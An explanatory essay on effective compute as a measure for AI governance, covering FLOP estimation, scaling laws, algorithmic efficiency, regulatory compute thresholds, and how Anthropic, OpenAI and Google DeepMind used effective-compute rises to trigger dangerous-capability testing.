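# Effective Compute as a Measure for AI Thresholds and Scaling Commitments

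## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023, governments and AI companies began using it to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeds a certain number of operations may have to run safety tests or notify a regulator. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Effective compute attempts to correct for this by adjusting the count for better training methods.

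### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running text through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce those errors. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication.

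FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

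Chips in a real training run don't run flat out. They wait for data to arrive from memory, or for another calculation to finish. So the count needs a correction for utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips actually reach:

training compute = number of chips × top speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Language models are typically trained at 20% to 60% utilisation, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the cluster would have performed about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and taken about 67 days to reach the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used in pre-training.

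Training compute can also be estimated from the design of the model, without reference to the hardware. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard rule of thumb, which is about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Running a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this rule used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

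Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The total also depends on what is counted. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded experimental versions and calculations repeated only to save memory. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware method and an architecture method in an annex to its guidelines for AI developers, and Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that either is acceptable if the error stays within 30%. That margin is small compared with the growth in the largest training runs, which grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a 30% error amounts to about two months of growth.

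The choice of which training stages to count matters more. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards: fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and giving it tools and better prompts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and that developers fine-tune the same pre-trained model repeatedly, so measuring it each time would be a heavy burden. By contrast, the recitals of the EU's AI Act include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total.

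The 1% figure is now out of date. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, used about 20% of its training compute in post-training, and Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have expected this a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the Act, and the simple link between pre-training and ability has been weakening since. The practical objection to counting every round of fine-tuning still seems right, but leaving fine-tuning out now misses a good deal of what makes a model capable.

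### Loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

Researchers judge a model's quality by its loss and its benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A loss of 2.3 is equivalent to choosing among about ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 to choosing between two. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, such as MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Researchers care little about loss for its own sake, but it changes smoothly as models grow, which benchmark scores often don't.

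That smoothness is what makes scaling laws possible. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss fell along a regular curve as compute rose. Loss never reaches zero, since no amount of training makes text fully predictable. If we subtract this unavoidable part, what remains is the reducible loss, and it falls as a power of training compute:

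L(C) = a·C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and researchers find the constants a and b by fitting the curve to training runs. The curve is a straight line with slope −b on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Every doubling of compute shrinks the reducible loss by the same percentage.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small models and measured b at 0.093. At that value, doubling the compute removes about 6% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which used different training text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, give a b of about 0.154, at which halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050, mostly because they fitted the curve to the whole loss without subtracting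 the irreducible part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows that the Hoffmann data also yield about 0.05 when fitted that way.

So the law has the same form in nearly every setting, but its constants vary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore classes it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The law also becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues matches their data well when it is fitted to every run. When it is fitted only to the lower-compute runs and used to predict runs with 50 times the compute, it does much worse, and its predictions deteriorate further as the gap widens. This is a problem for expressing a new model's ability in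 terms of an older curve, because new models tend to lie beyond the range the curve was fitted to.

### Algorithmic efficiency

A scaling law describes one way of training. If the method changes, the curve moves.

Suppose two models do equally well on every test, but one took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other took 10^24. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a training method produces per operation, so the second model's method is three times as efficient. Its developer can use less compute for the same performance, or use the full 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better model. With Gundlach and colleagues' value of b, using the full amount would lower the reducible loss by about 10%.

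Chinchilla is a real example of an efficiency gain that required only a better division of the compute budget between model size and training text, with no new chip or architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the budget to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla used the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks, including MMLU by more than 7%. Applying Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss formula to both models suggests that a well-divided run could have matched Gopher with roughly a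 quarter to a third of its compute.

Other gains come from better architectures, cleaner data and improved ways of adjusting the parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates the combined rate of all these gains. In one version of its model, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8.8 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2 to 18.7 months, so it is much clearer that the compute needed is falling than how fast.

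### Why governance counts compute

Regulators would presumably prefer to measure danger directly, but tests of dangerous abilities need at least a partly trained model, and some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, have to be in place before then. Developers know the compute in advance because large runs are so expensive that companies usually get one attempt, which they plan around a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks.

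Compute is also hard to hide. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, under what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider has a record of how much compute it used and doesn't need to see the model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a science brief, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because even developers have trouble verifying what goes on inside their own models. A developer that cheats by using less compute gets a weaker model, at least until its methods improve. By contrast, a developer may be able to lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

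Compute is linked to risk through several steps. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater ability, and greater ability with more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these correlations is imperfect. Ability can also rise abruptly as loss falls. Early versions of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. They may be correct, but real tasks often give no credit for nearly right answers either. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk but still the best available first filter, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

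Better training methods weaken a compute threshold even as a first filter, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model while the number in the policy or statute stays fixed. If Ho and colleagues' estimated halving time of 8.8 months held for two years, a developer could then do with a given amount of compute what would have taken 6.6 times as much at the start. The ends of their confidence interval give factors of 2.4 and 52. A threshold that sensibly separated worrying models from harmless ones when it was written would, two years later, let through models it was meant to catch, and the number missed would be hard to estimate precisely.

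### Three jobs for a threshold

How serious a problem this is depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold can trigger testing, mark a level of danger, or bring a developer under a law, and a number that works well for one purpose may work poorly for another.

A testing trigger only has to indicate when a model should be tested again. Setting it off too early wastes some staff time on a harmless model, but setting it off too late may leave a dangerous ability undetected, so it makes sense to set the trigger low and accept false alarms. A crude measure is good enough for this purpose if it rises whenever models become more capable. Raw FLOP does not rise when a developer improves its methods and keeps its compute budget the same.

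Using a compute threshold to mark a danger level is much harder, because it assumes that models above the threshold can do something dangerous, such as give serious help with a cyberattack, that models below it cannot. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds in general as prompting closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to inspect but generally not which safeguards to require, apart from a few precautions that a developer could drop if they proved unnecessary. They would base other safeguards on tests of the model itself. This seems right, because a FLOP threshold has no fixed relation to any particular ability, and whatever relation it had when it was set weakens with each improvement in training.

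A legal threshold must be a number that a developer can calculate in advance and an authority can check afterwards. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, and so subject to certain duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Higher thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 of a since-revoked US executive order, single out the most advanced models. Whether better training methods undermine a legal threshold depends on which models the law is meant to cover. Erben and colleagues advise using compute to find the ten or twenty most advanced models in the world. Efficiency matters less for that purpose, because leading developers have tended to use the compute they save for even larger training runs. A legislature that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering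 the threshold as methods improve, and each cut would bring in many more models for the regulator to assess.

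## What effective compute means

Effective compute is the amount of training compute that a fixed, older training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the older method would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the model's effective compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Reading compute off a curve

The comparison needs a fixed reference recipe, which consists of one architecture, one body of training data and one training method. The developer trains models of several sizes with this recipe and plots their performance against their training compute to get the reference curve. To find a new model's effective compute, the developer measures the model's performance and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the same level.

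If the measure of performance is loss, the curve is a scaling law, L(C) = a·C^(−b), where L is the reducible loss. Solving for compute gives

effective compute = (a / L)^(1/b)

where L is now the reducible loss of the new model. The algorithmic multiplier compares this figure with the raw FLOP that the developer actually spent:

algorithmic multiplier = effective compute ÷ training compute

A model that comes from the reference recipe itself has a multiplier of 1.

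Most policies only need to know how far effective compute has risen since some earlier model. The constant a then cancels:

rise in effective compute = (L_old / L_new)^(1/b)

So the developer doesn't need to know exactly where either model sits on the curve, as long as it knows the slope and the irreducible loss. But 1/b is large. If b is 0.1, 1/b is 10, so a 1% error in the reducible loss changes effective compute by about 10%.

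### A worked example

In this example, b is 0.097, a value chosen for illustration. A developer last ran a full set of safety tests on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. That model's loss corresponds to 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the reference curve. The developer then trains a new model with twice the compute, a better architecture and cleaner text. The new model's loss corresponds to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same curve.

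| | Last tested model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2× |
| Algorithmic multiplier | 2 | 6 | 3× |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6× |
| Reducible loss | 0.50 | 0.42 | −16% |

The scaling law links the last two rows. Since 6^(−0.097) is about 0.84, a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a 16% fall in reducible loss. Doubling the compute with the old methods would have cut this loss by only about 6.5%, and the better methods account for the rest of the fall.

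In practice, the developer measures the loss first and then infers the effective compute from it. A small drop in loss can correspond to a large rise in effective compute. If the irreducible loss on this text were 1.60, the total loss would have fallen from 2.10 to 2.02, a drop of less than 4%. That drop is equivalent to a sixfold rise in effective compute, enough to require new tests under a policy with a fourfold trigger. The same trigger applied to raw FLOP would not have required them.

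### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists have long measured progress in algorithms by how much less computation newer algorithms need to solve the same problem. In one benchmark of 1,892 problems, run on fixed hardware, commercial optimisation software doubled in speed about every 13 months over 21 years.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite that benchmark and apply the same approach to AI. They also give an early definition of effective compute, which compares the FLOP used to train the leading models of 2018 with the FLOP it would have taken to "scale up" the models of 2012 until they were equally capable. Scaling up means adding compute, parameters and enough data to avoid overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning from them), with some tuning but no more sophisticated changes.

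That last restriction matters because people with a lot of compute tend to find clever ways to use it. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a much larger budget, but nobody can observe that. The closest substitute they could think of was to give the problem to clever physicists and mathematicians who had never seen modern machine learning and keep the field's results from them, which would be very expensive. Scaling up an old method is a less interesting comparison, but researchers can measure part of it and extrapolate the rest.

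Forecasters adopted a similar convention. They estimated how much compute a future AI system would need with the algorithms of a fixed year, then counted later improvements in algorithms as extra compute. If a system would need 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms become ten times as efficient, a developer could build it with 10^29. This puts bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms on one scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still works this way. It lists several things that effective compute leaves out, but treats the concept as useful enough to keep, partly because major AI companies use it in their own planning.

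### The wording in company policies

AI companies began using the term in their safety policies in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used it in September, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used it in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the term differently from the 2023 version. All these policies use a rise in effective compute to decide when to test a model again, but their definitions of the term differ.

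| Policy | Definition of effective compute | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model with no improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques | Model capabilities, for example loss on a test set |
| OpenAI, 2023 | None | None |
| Google, 2024 | A measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute | Not specified |
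| Anthropic, 2025 | A K-fold rise is an improvement equal to that from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K | A weighted mix of datasets, for example in coding and science |

Anthropic's 2023 definition is the closest to the formal one. It defines effective compute as the compute a model would have needed with no improvements, but it doesn't specify the date from which improvements are counted. Using the techniques of 2020 as the baseline would give a very different amount than using those of 2023.

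The 2025 definition avoids this problem by using only ratios between models. A rise of K means K times as much, so 1x means that two models perform equally well. Anthropic uses it that way in another part of the policy, where a model has "comparable or greater capabilities" than another if it stands at 1x or more. But the definition still depends on which model is the baseline. The natural choice is the last model to go through full testing, since the check is meant to find out whether a new model is notably more capable than that one. The baseline would then change after every round of tests, which affects the result only if the developer's recipes have scaling curves with different slopes. In the worked example, if the last tested model's recipe had a b of 0.12 instead of 0.097, the same 16% fall in loss would count as a rise of about 4.3 times instead of six.

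The two Anthropic definitions also differ on post-training. The 2023 wording covers improvements in fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so a model improved by fine-tuning should have had higher effective compute. The 2025 wording covers only a pre-trained model's performance. Anthropic tracks later improvements in calendar time instead, because it says it does not yet have a metric for them. In practice the change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 policy also had a calendar-time rule for fine-tuning and tools. Presumably Anthropic never expected test-set loss to capture those gains.

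Google describes effective compute mainly by its ingredients, and does not specify which test of performance is used to combine them. It says that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the 6ND rule, under which six times the compute allows about 2.4 times as many parameters if the developer increases parameters and training text in equal proportion. But the conversion only works when the rise comes from a larger training run. If the rise comes entirely from better algorithms, the model needn't be any larger, and Google cautions that effective compute and model size have no direct relationship.

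OpenAI did not define the term. It used it once, in a promise to run evaluations whenever there is "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Under any of the other definitions, a breakthrough that improved the model would already raise its effective compute, so it's odd to list it separately. OpenAI may have meant something close to raw FLOP, or it may have wanted to cover improvements made after pre-training. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the company discovers a much better prompting technique and therefore expects critical cybersecurity risk within six months. This supports the second explanation, because such a discovery would not change pre-training loss.

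Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, or when in a model's lifecycle to take it. Each of these policies leaves at least one of those questions open. That is tolerable for an internal rule of thumb, since the same staff will probably make the same choices each time, but it means that a fourfold rise at Anthropic and a sixfold rise at Google are not measured on the same scale.

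### Results or ingredients

Effective compute can be estimated in two ways. One is to measure the finished model's performance and find the matching point on the reference curve (the output reading). The other is to multiply the raw FLOP by the gain from each improvement in the training recipe, as measured in separate experiments (the input reading).

Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by what training produces, but they calculate it from the amount of compute used. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 25. They multiplied the two and estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 7.5 million. But the largest runs of that period included AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and no one had scaled up a 2012 model until it could play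 Go that well. The estimate is therefore valid only if a gain measured on image recognition carries over to very different tasks.

Hernandez and Brown thought that 25 was probably too low for this purpose. Machine translation had become about 60 times as efficient in three years. They also suspected that the largest gains come before measurement can start, when a new method first makes an ability practical. They suggested that DQN, an early system for playing video games, could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute or more to reach the level of AlphaGo, the Go program. When the old method would need an astronomical amount of compute, the resulting figure might mean very little, and they recommended looking at the whole curve. This is a weakness of the output reading, which gives no useful figure when the reference recipe could never plausibly reach the new model's performance.

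The input reading has a different weakness, because gains don't reliably multiply. Two improvements may fix the same problem, so that having both is little better than having one. An improvement's value can also change with scale. *GATE* gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a model with 10^5 parameters but cuts it tenfold for one with 10^15. A developer that measured the gain on the small model and applied it to the large one would underestimate the gain by a factor of five.

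*Algorithmic progress in language models* takes an approach between the two. It treats better algorithms as equivalent to extra parameters and extra data, and estimates the size of both effects from the performance of published models. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of "effective parameters" and "effective data". If both doubled every year, effective compute would double every six months.

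For an ordinary training run, the two readings should roughly agree. They differ when something other than compute and known improvements affects the result, most commonly better training data. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP and estimates from experiments that a new architecture contributes a factor of 2 and a better optimiser a factor of 1.5. The input reading is then 3 × 10^25. But the developer also replaced much of its web text with cleaner material, and nobody measured the effect. The finished model performs as well as one trained with the reference recipe on 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A third factor for data could in principle account for the difference, but Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure data quality.

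Distillation can create a much wider gap between the two readings. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the student picks up some of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. A student that took 10^24 FLOP, with the same threefold gain in methods, has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 on the input reading. If it performs as well as the reference recipe does at 3 × 10^25, the output reading is ten times higher. The multiplier of 30 accurately describes the student, but it doesn't mean the developer has a method 30 times as efficient. Most of the compute went into training the teacher, and the developer can't count on the same gain for a model that has no stronger teacher.

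A failed run makes the readings differ in the other direction. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the same improved recipe but chooses a bad learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step changes the parameters), and the model stops improving early. The input reading is still 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the model might only match the reference recipe at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its multiplier would then be 0.75, which is worse than if the developer had used the old method. The input reading describes this model poorly, but it is a decent guess at what the developer could produce by fixing the mistake and trying again.

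The output reading seems clearly better for deciding whether to test a finished model. The input reading can lead a developer to test a weak model unnecessarily after a failed run, or to leave a capable model untested when its gains came from better data or distillation. But the input reading is available before training starts, so a developer planning a large run could use it to guess when the next tests will be due, then check that guess against the model's performance during training.

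### How it differs from similar measures

Better chips do not raise effective compute by themselves. They perform more operations per second, or more per dollar, but a given recipe needs the same number of operations on a fast chip as on a slow one. Heim and Koessler criticise the EU's AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to adjust its compute threshold, and they suspect that the drafters misunderstood what hardware efficiency does. Cheaper computation lets more companies reach a threshold, but it does not make a model that has just reached the threshold more capable.

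The boundary between algorithms and hardware needs careful definition. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, for instance, and some designs skip calculations that contribute little. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) proposes counting "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would need if it skipped nothing and used the same precision throughout. The paper argues that without a fixed measure like this, every engineering gain could be absorbed into a new definition of compute. Effective compute carries the same risk, because a developer that changes how it counts operations changes its multiplier even if its models perform the same.

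Training cost depends on hardware and algorithms, among other things. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling costs both to cheaper compute and to algorithms that need less of it. Together, these factors can reduce cost far faster than either would alone. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to reach a particular accuracy in image recognition had fallen tenfold over about four years. Entrants in the DawnBench competition cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Cheaper cloud services, better use of the chips and better algorithms all contributed. Cost is the right measure of who can afford to train a model, but a poor guide to how capable the model is.

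Equal gains on a benchmark are rarely equally impressive. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Effective compute converts both improvements into a common unit, the extra compute the reference recipe would have needed to achieve them. But the conversion adds no information about danger. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it, and they worry that a figure combining compute with capability will look more comprehensive than it is.

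Effective compute also hides how much of a model's total comes from raw compute and how much from efficiency. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the reference recipe has the same effective compute as one trained with 10^24 FLOP using a recipe ten times as efficient. Reporting raw FLOP alongside effective compute would let readers tell the two models apart. *GATE* notes that the concept also does not separate progress that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from progress that creates new ones. This distinction matters for policy because reducing the compute needed for existing abilities puts them within reach of more people, while new abilities may need safeguards that nobody has built yet.

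Compute-equivalent gain is the easiest of these measures to confuse with effective compute, because it also expresses an improvement as a multiple of compute. But it applies to a single post-training technique, while effective compute describes a whole model. If a better way of prompting improves a model as much as five times the pre-training compute would have, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Multiplying the model's effective compute by that gain to get a figure for the finished system would at least avoid double counting under Anthropic's 2025 definition, which covers only the pre-trained model. Under the 2023 definition, it might count some improvements twice, because effective compute was already supposed to include improvements in fine-tuning.

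## Effective compute as a trigger for safety testing in company policies

Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities can take weeks, so a developer can't do it every day of a training run. But if it waits until the end, it may find that it has already built a dangerous model and has no plan for protecting it. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tried to solve this problem: they planned to test again whenever effective compute had risen by a fixed multiple. Anthropic explained its multiple in the most detail, and removed it from its policy in 2026.

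### Anthropic's 2023 procedure

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised not to train an ASL-3 model until its security was good enough that criminal groups were unlikely to steal it.

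A developer could easily break such a promise by accident. It trains models in a few discrete sizes, and a half-trained model is hard to test. Serious tests also require fine-tuning the model first, which takes time. A model might therefore go from harmless to dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic's solution was to test at regular intervals, with tests sensitive enough to give a warning well before the real danger. The procedure had five steps:

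1. Anthropic designs warning tests that go off at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. This sixfold gap is the safety buffer.
2. It runs the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if that happens in the middle of a training run. It also runs them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.
3. If the tests go off and the security measures for the next level are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training.
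4. If the measures are not ready, it pauses training and investigates. If the tests turn out to have been too sensitive, it writes new ones and amends the policy before continuing. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until the measures are in place.
5. If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic immediately locks down access to its weights (the trained parameters), and senior staff decide whether to delete them.

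Anthropic could start with an inexpensive test, such as a multiple-choice exam on a dangerous subject, and run the more expensive tests only if the model scored well. If all went to plan, a model that had just triggered the tests would still be somewhat below the level of real concern.

Anthropic wanted to keep training the model during the tests, which could take it further past the warning level, so the buffer had to cover this training as well as the gap between tests. A partly trained model may also do worse on the tests than the finished model would, because it has not had all its fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning before each mid-training test and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining difference.

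### How much margin the buffer left

Suppose the warning tests go off at an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, and the real danger begins at 6 × 10^26. Anthropic tests a model at just under 10^26 FLOP, and the tests don't go off. The next test is due after a fourfold rise, at just under 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and this time they do. The model is now almost four times past the warning level, and another 1.5-fold rise would make it dangerous. In general, the worst case leaves

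remaining margin = safety buffer ÷ testing interval

which here is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

The margin is typically larger than in the worst case. If the last clean test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the fourfold interval (on a logarithmic scale), the next test will happen at about twice the warning level on average, which leaves a threefold margin. Even in the worst case, a training run that took 60 days to reach the test could continue at the same pace for about 30 more days before using up the margin, which is probably enough time to finish a round of tests.

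Measurement errors reduce the same margin. If Anthropic underestimated the rise in effective compute by a factor of 1.5, it would measure a fourfold rise when the true rise was sixfold. In the worst case, testing would then begin just as the model became dangerous. If Anthropic underestimated the rise by a factor of three, the true interval between tests would be twelvefold, and in a little more than a quarter of cases the model would already be past the danger level when testing first began.

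It is easy to misestimate effective compute by a factor of 1.5. In the earlier worked example, a sixfold rise in effective compute lowered the total loss from 2.10 to 2.02, and a fourfold rise would have lowered it to 2.04. An error of less than 1% in the total loss is therefore enough to use up the whole margin. Using a different baseline in the same example had nearly as large an effect, reducing the estimated rise from sixfold to 4.3-fold.

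These errors don't accumulate from one round of tests to the next, because only the rise in effective compute since the last full round matters. A full round measures the dangerous abilities directly, so if the tests work, a model that passes is below the warning level even if the developer badly misjudged its effective compute.

More fundamentally, Anthropic didn't know whether the buffer was sixfold. To place a warning test at a sixth of the dangerous level, a developer has to know how quickly an ability, such as giving useful advice on weapons, grows with effective compute. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. Anthropic considered the risk minimal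 because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It may have been right, but if the true buffer was only fourfold, there was no margin in the worst case, even with perfect measurements of effective compute.

### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold triggers

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run evaluations after every twofold rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind aimed, in its May 2024 framework, to run them after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The companies had no shared definition of effective compute, so OpenAI's trigger was not necessarily three times as sensitive as Google DeepMind's. Under any definition, the buffer a developer needs is the testing interval multiplied by the worst-case margin it wants to keep. For a margin of 1.5, a developer that tests at every twofold rise needs a threefold buffer, and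 one that tests at every sixfold rise needs a ninefold buffer. With Anthropic's sixfold buffer, a sixfold interval would leave no margin.

How often each trigger fires depends on how fast effective compute grows. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. The table below also includes ninefold and 81-fold annual growth, which Anthropic's 2026 policy uses to illustrate normal and doubled paces of progress.

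| Trigger | Months between tests at 9x a year | At 15x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 6x (Google, 2024) | 9.8 | 7.9 | 4.9 |

These intervals make Anthropic's fourfold trigger look almost redundant, because the company had also promised to test every three months. Effective compute would have to grow more than 256-fold a year to rise fourfold in less than three months. With steady growth at any plausible rate, the three-month deadline would always have come first.

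But growth is not steady within a single training run, because a new model starts from nothing and overtakes the previous one partway through. Suppose a run lasts 80 days and the finished model has four times the effective compute of the last model tested. If effective compute rises in proportion to the compute spent, the new model matches the old one on about day 20, and the fourfold rise happens over the remaining 60 days. A larger run on a bigger cluster could produce a 16-fold rise between two quarterly tests. The fourfold trigger required Anthropic to test twice during such a run, while the calendar rule would not have. The trigger was therefore mainly useful for catching large jumps during training, especially when a developer was about to train a much bigger model.

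Anthropic expected to need more frequent tests as the stakes rose. It suggested that higher safety levels might require tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for faster progress in post-training. A twofold interval with the original sixfold buffer would have doubled the worst-case margin from 1.5-fold to threefold.

### The 2024 revision

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and kept the fourfold trigger, but it changed almost everything around it. Testing now had two stages, which Anthropic retained in the version of May 2025. A preliminary assessment would determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

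- Its effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

If neither applied, Anthropic did not have to test further, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment. In a full assessment, staff had to identify the most likely ways to misuse the model, test it without its safety training, and consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as tools or fine-tuning. They also had to forecast how much better the model might do by the next round. If they could not show that the model was well below the danger level, Anthropic would treat it as having reached that level. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, which was arguably a better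 safeguard than the exact number in the trigger.

Anthropic extended the calendar rule from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well. Its most recent round finished three days late because staff were still refining their methods. The company also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A rushed test that underestimates a model may be worse than a careful one three months later, because it gives false reassurance. The longer interval therefore seems defensible, although it also meant that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for twice as long.

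The change also aligned the two triggers almost exactly. A fourfold rise every six months is 16-fold growth a year. If effective compute grows more slowly than that, the calendar rule triggers testing first, and if it grows faster, the fourfold rule does. At 15-fold growth, the two rules would trigger testing within a few days of each other.

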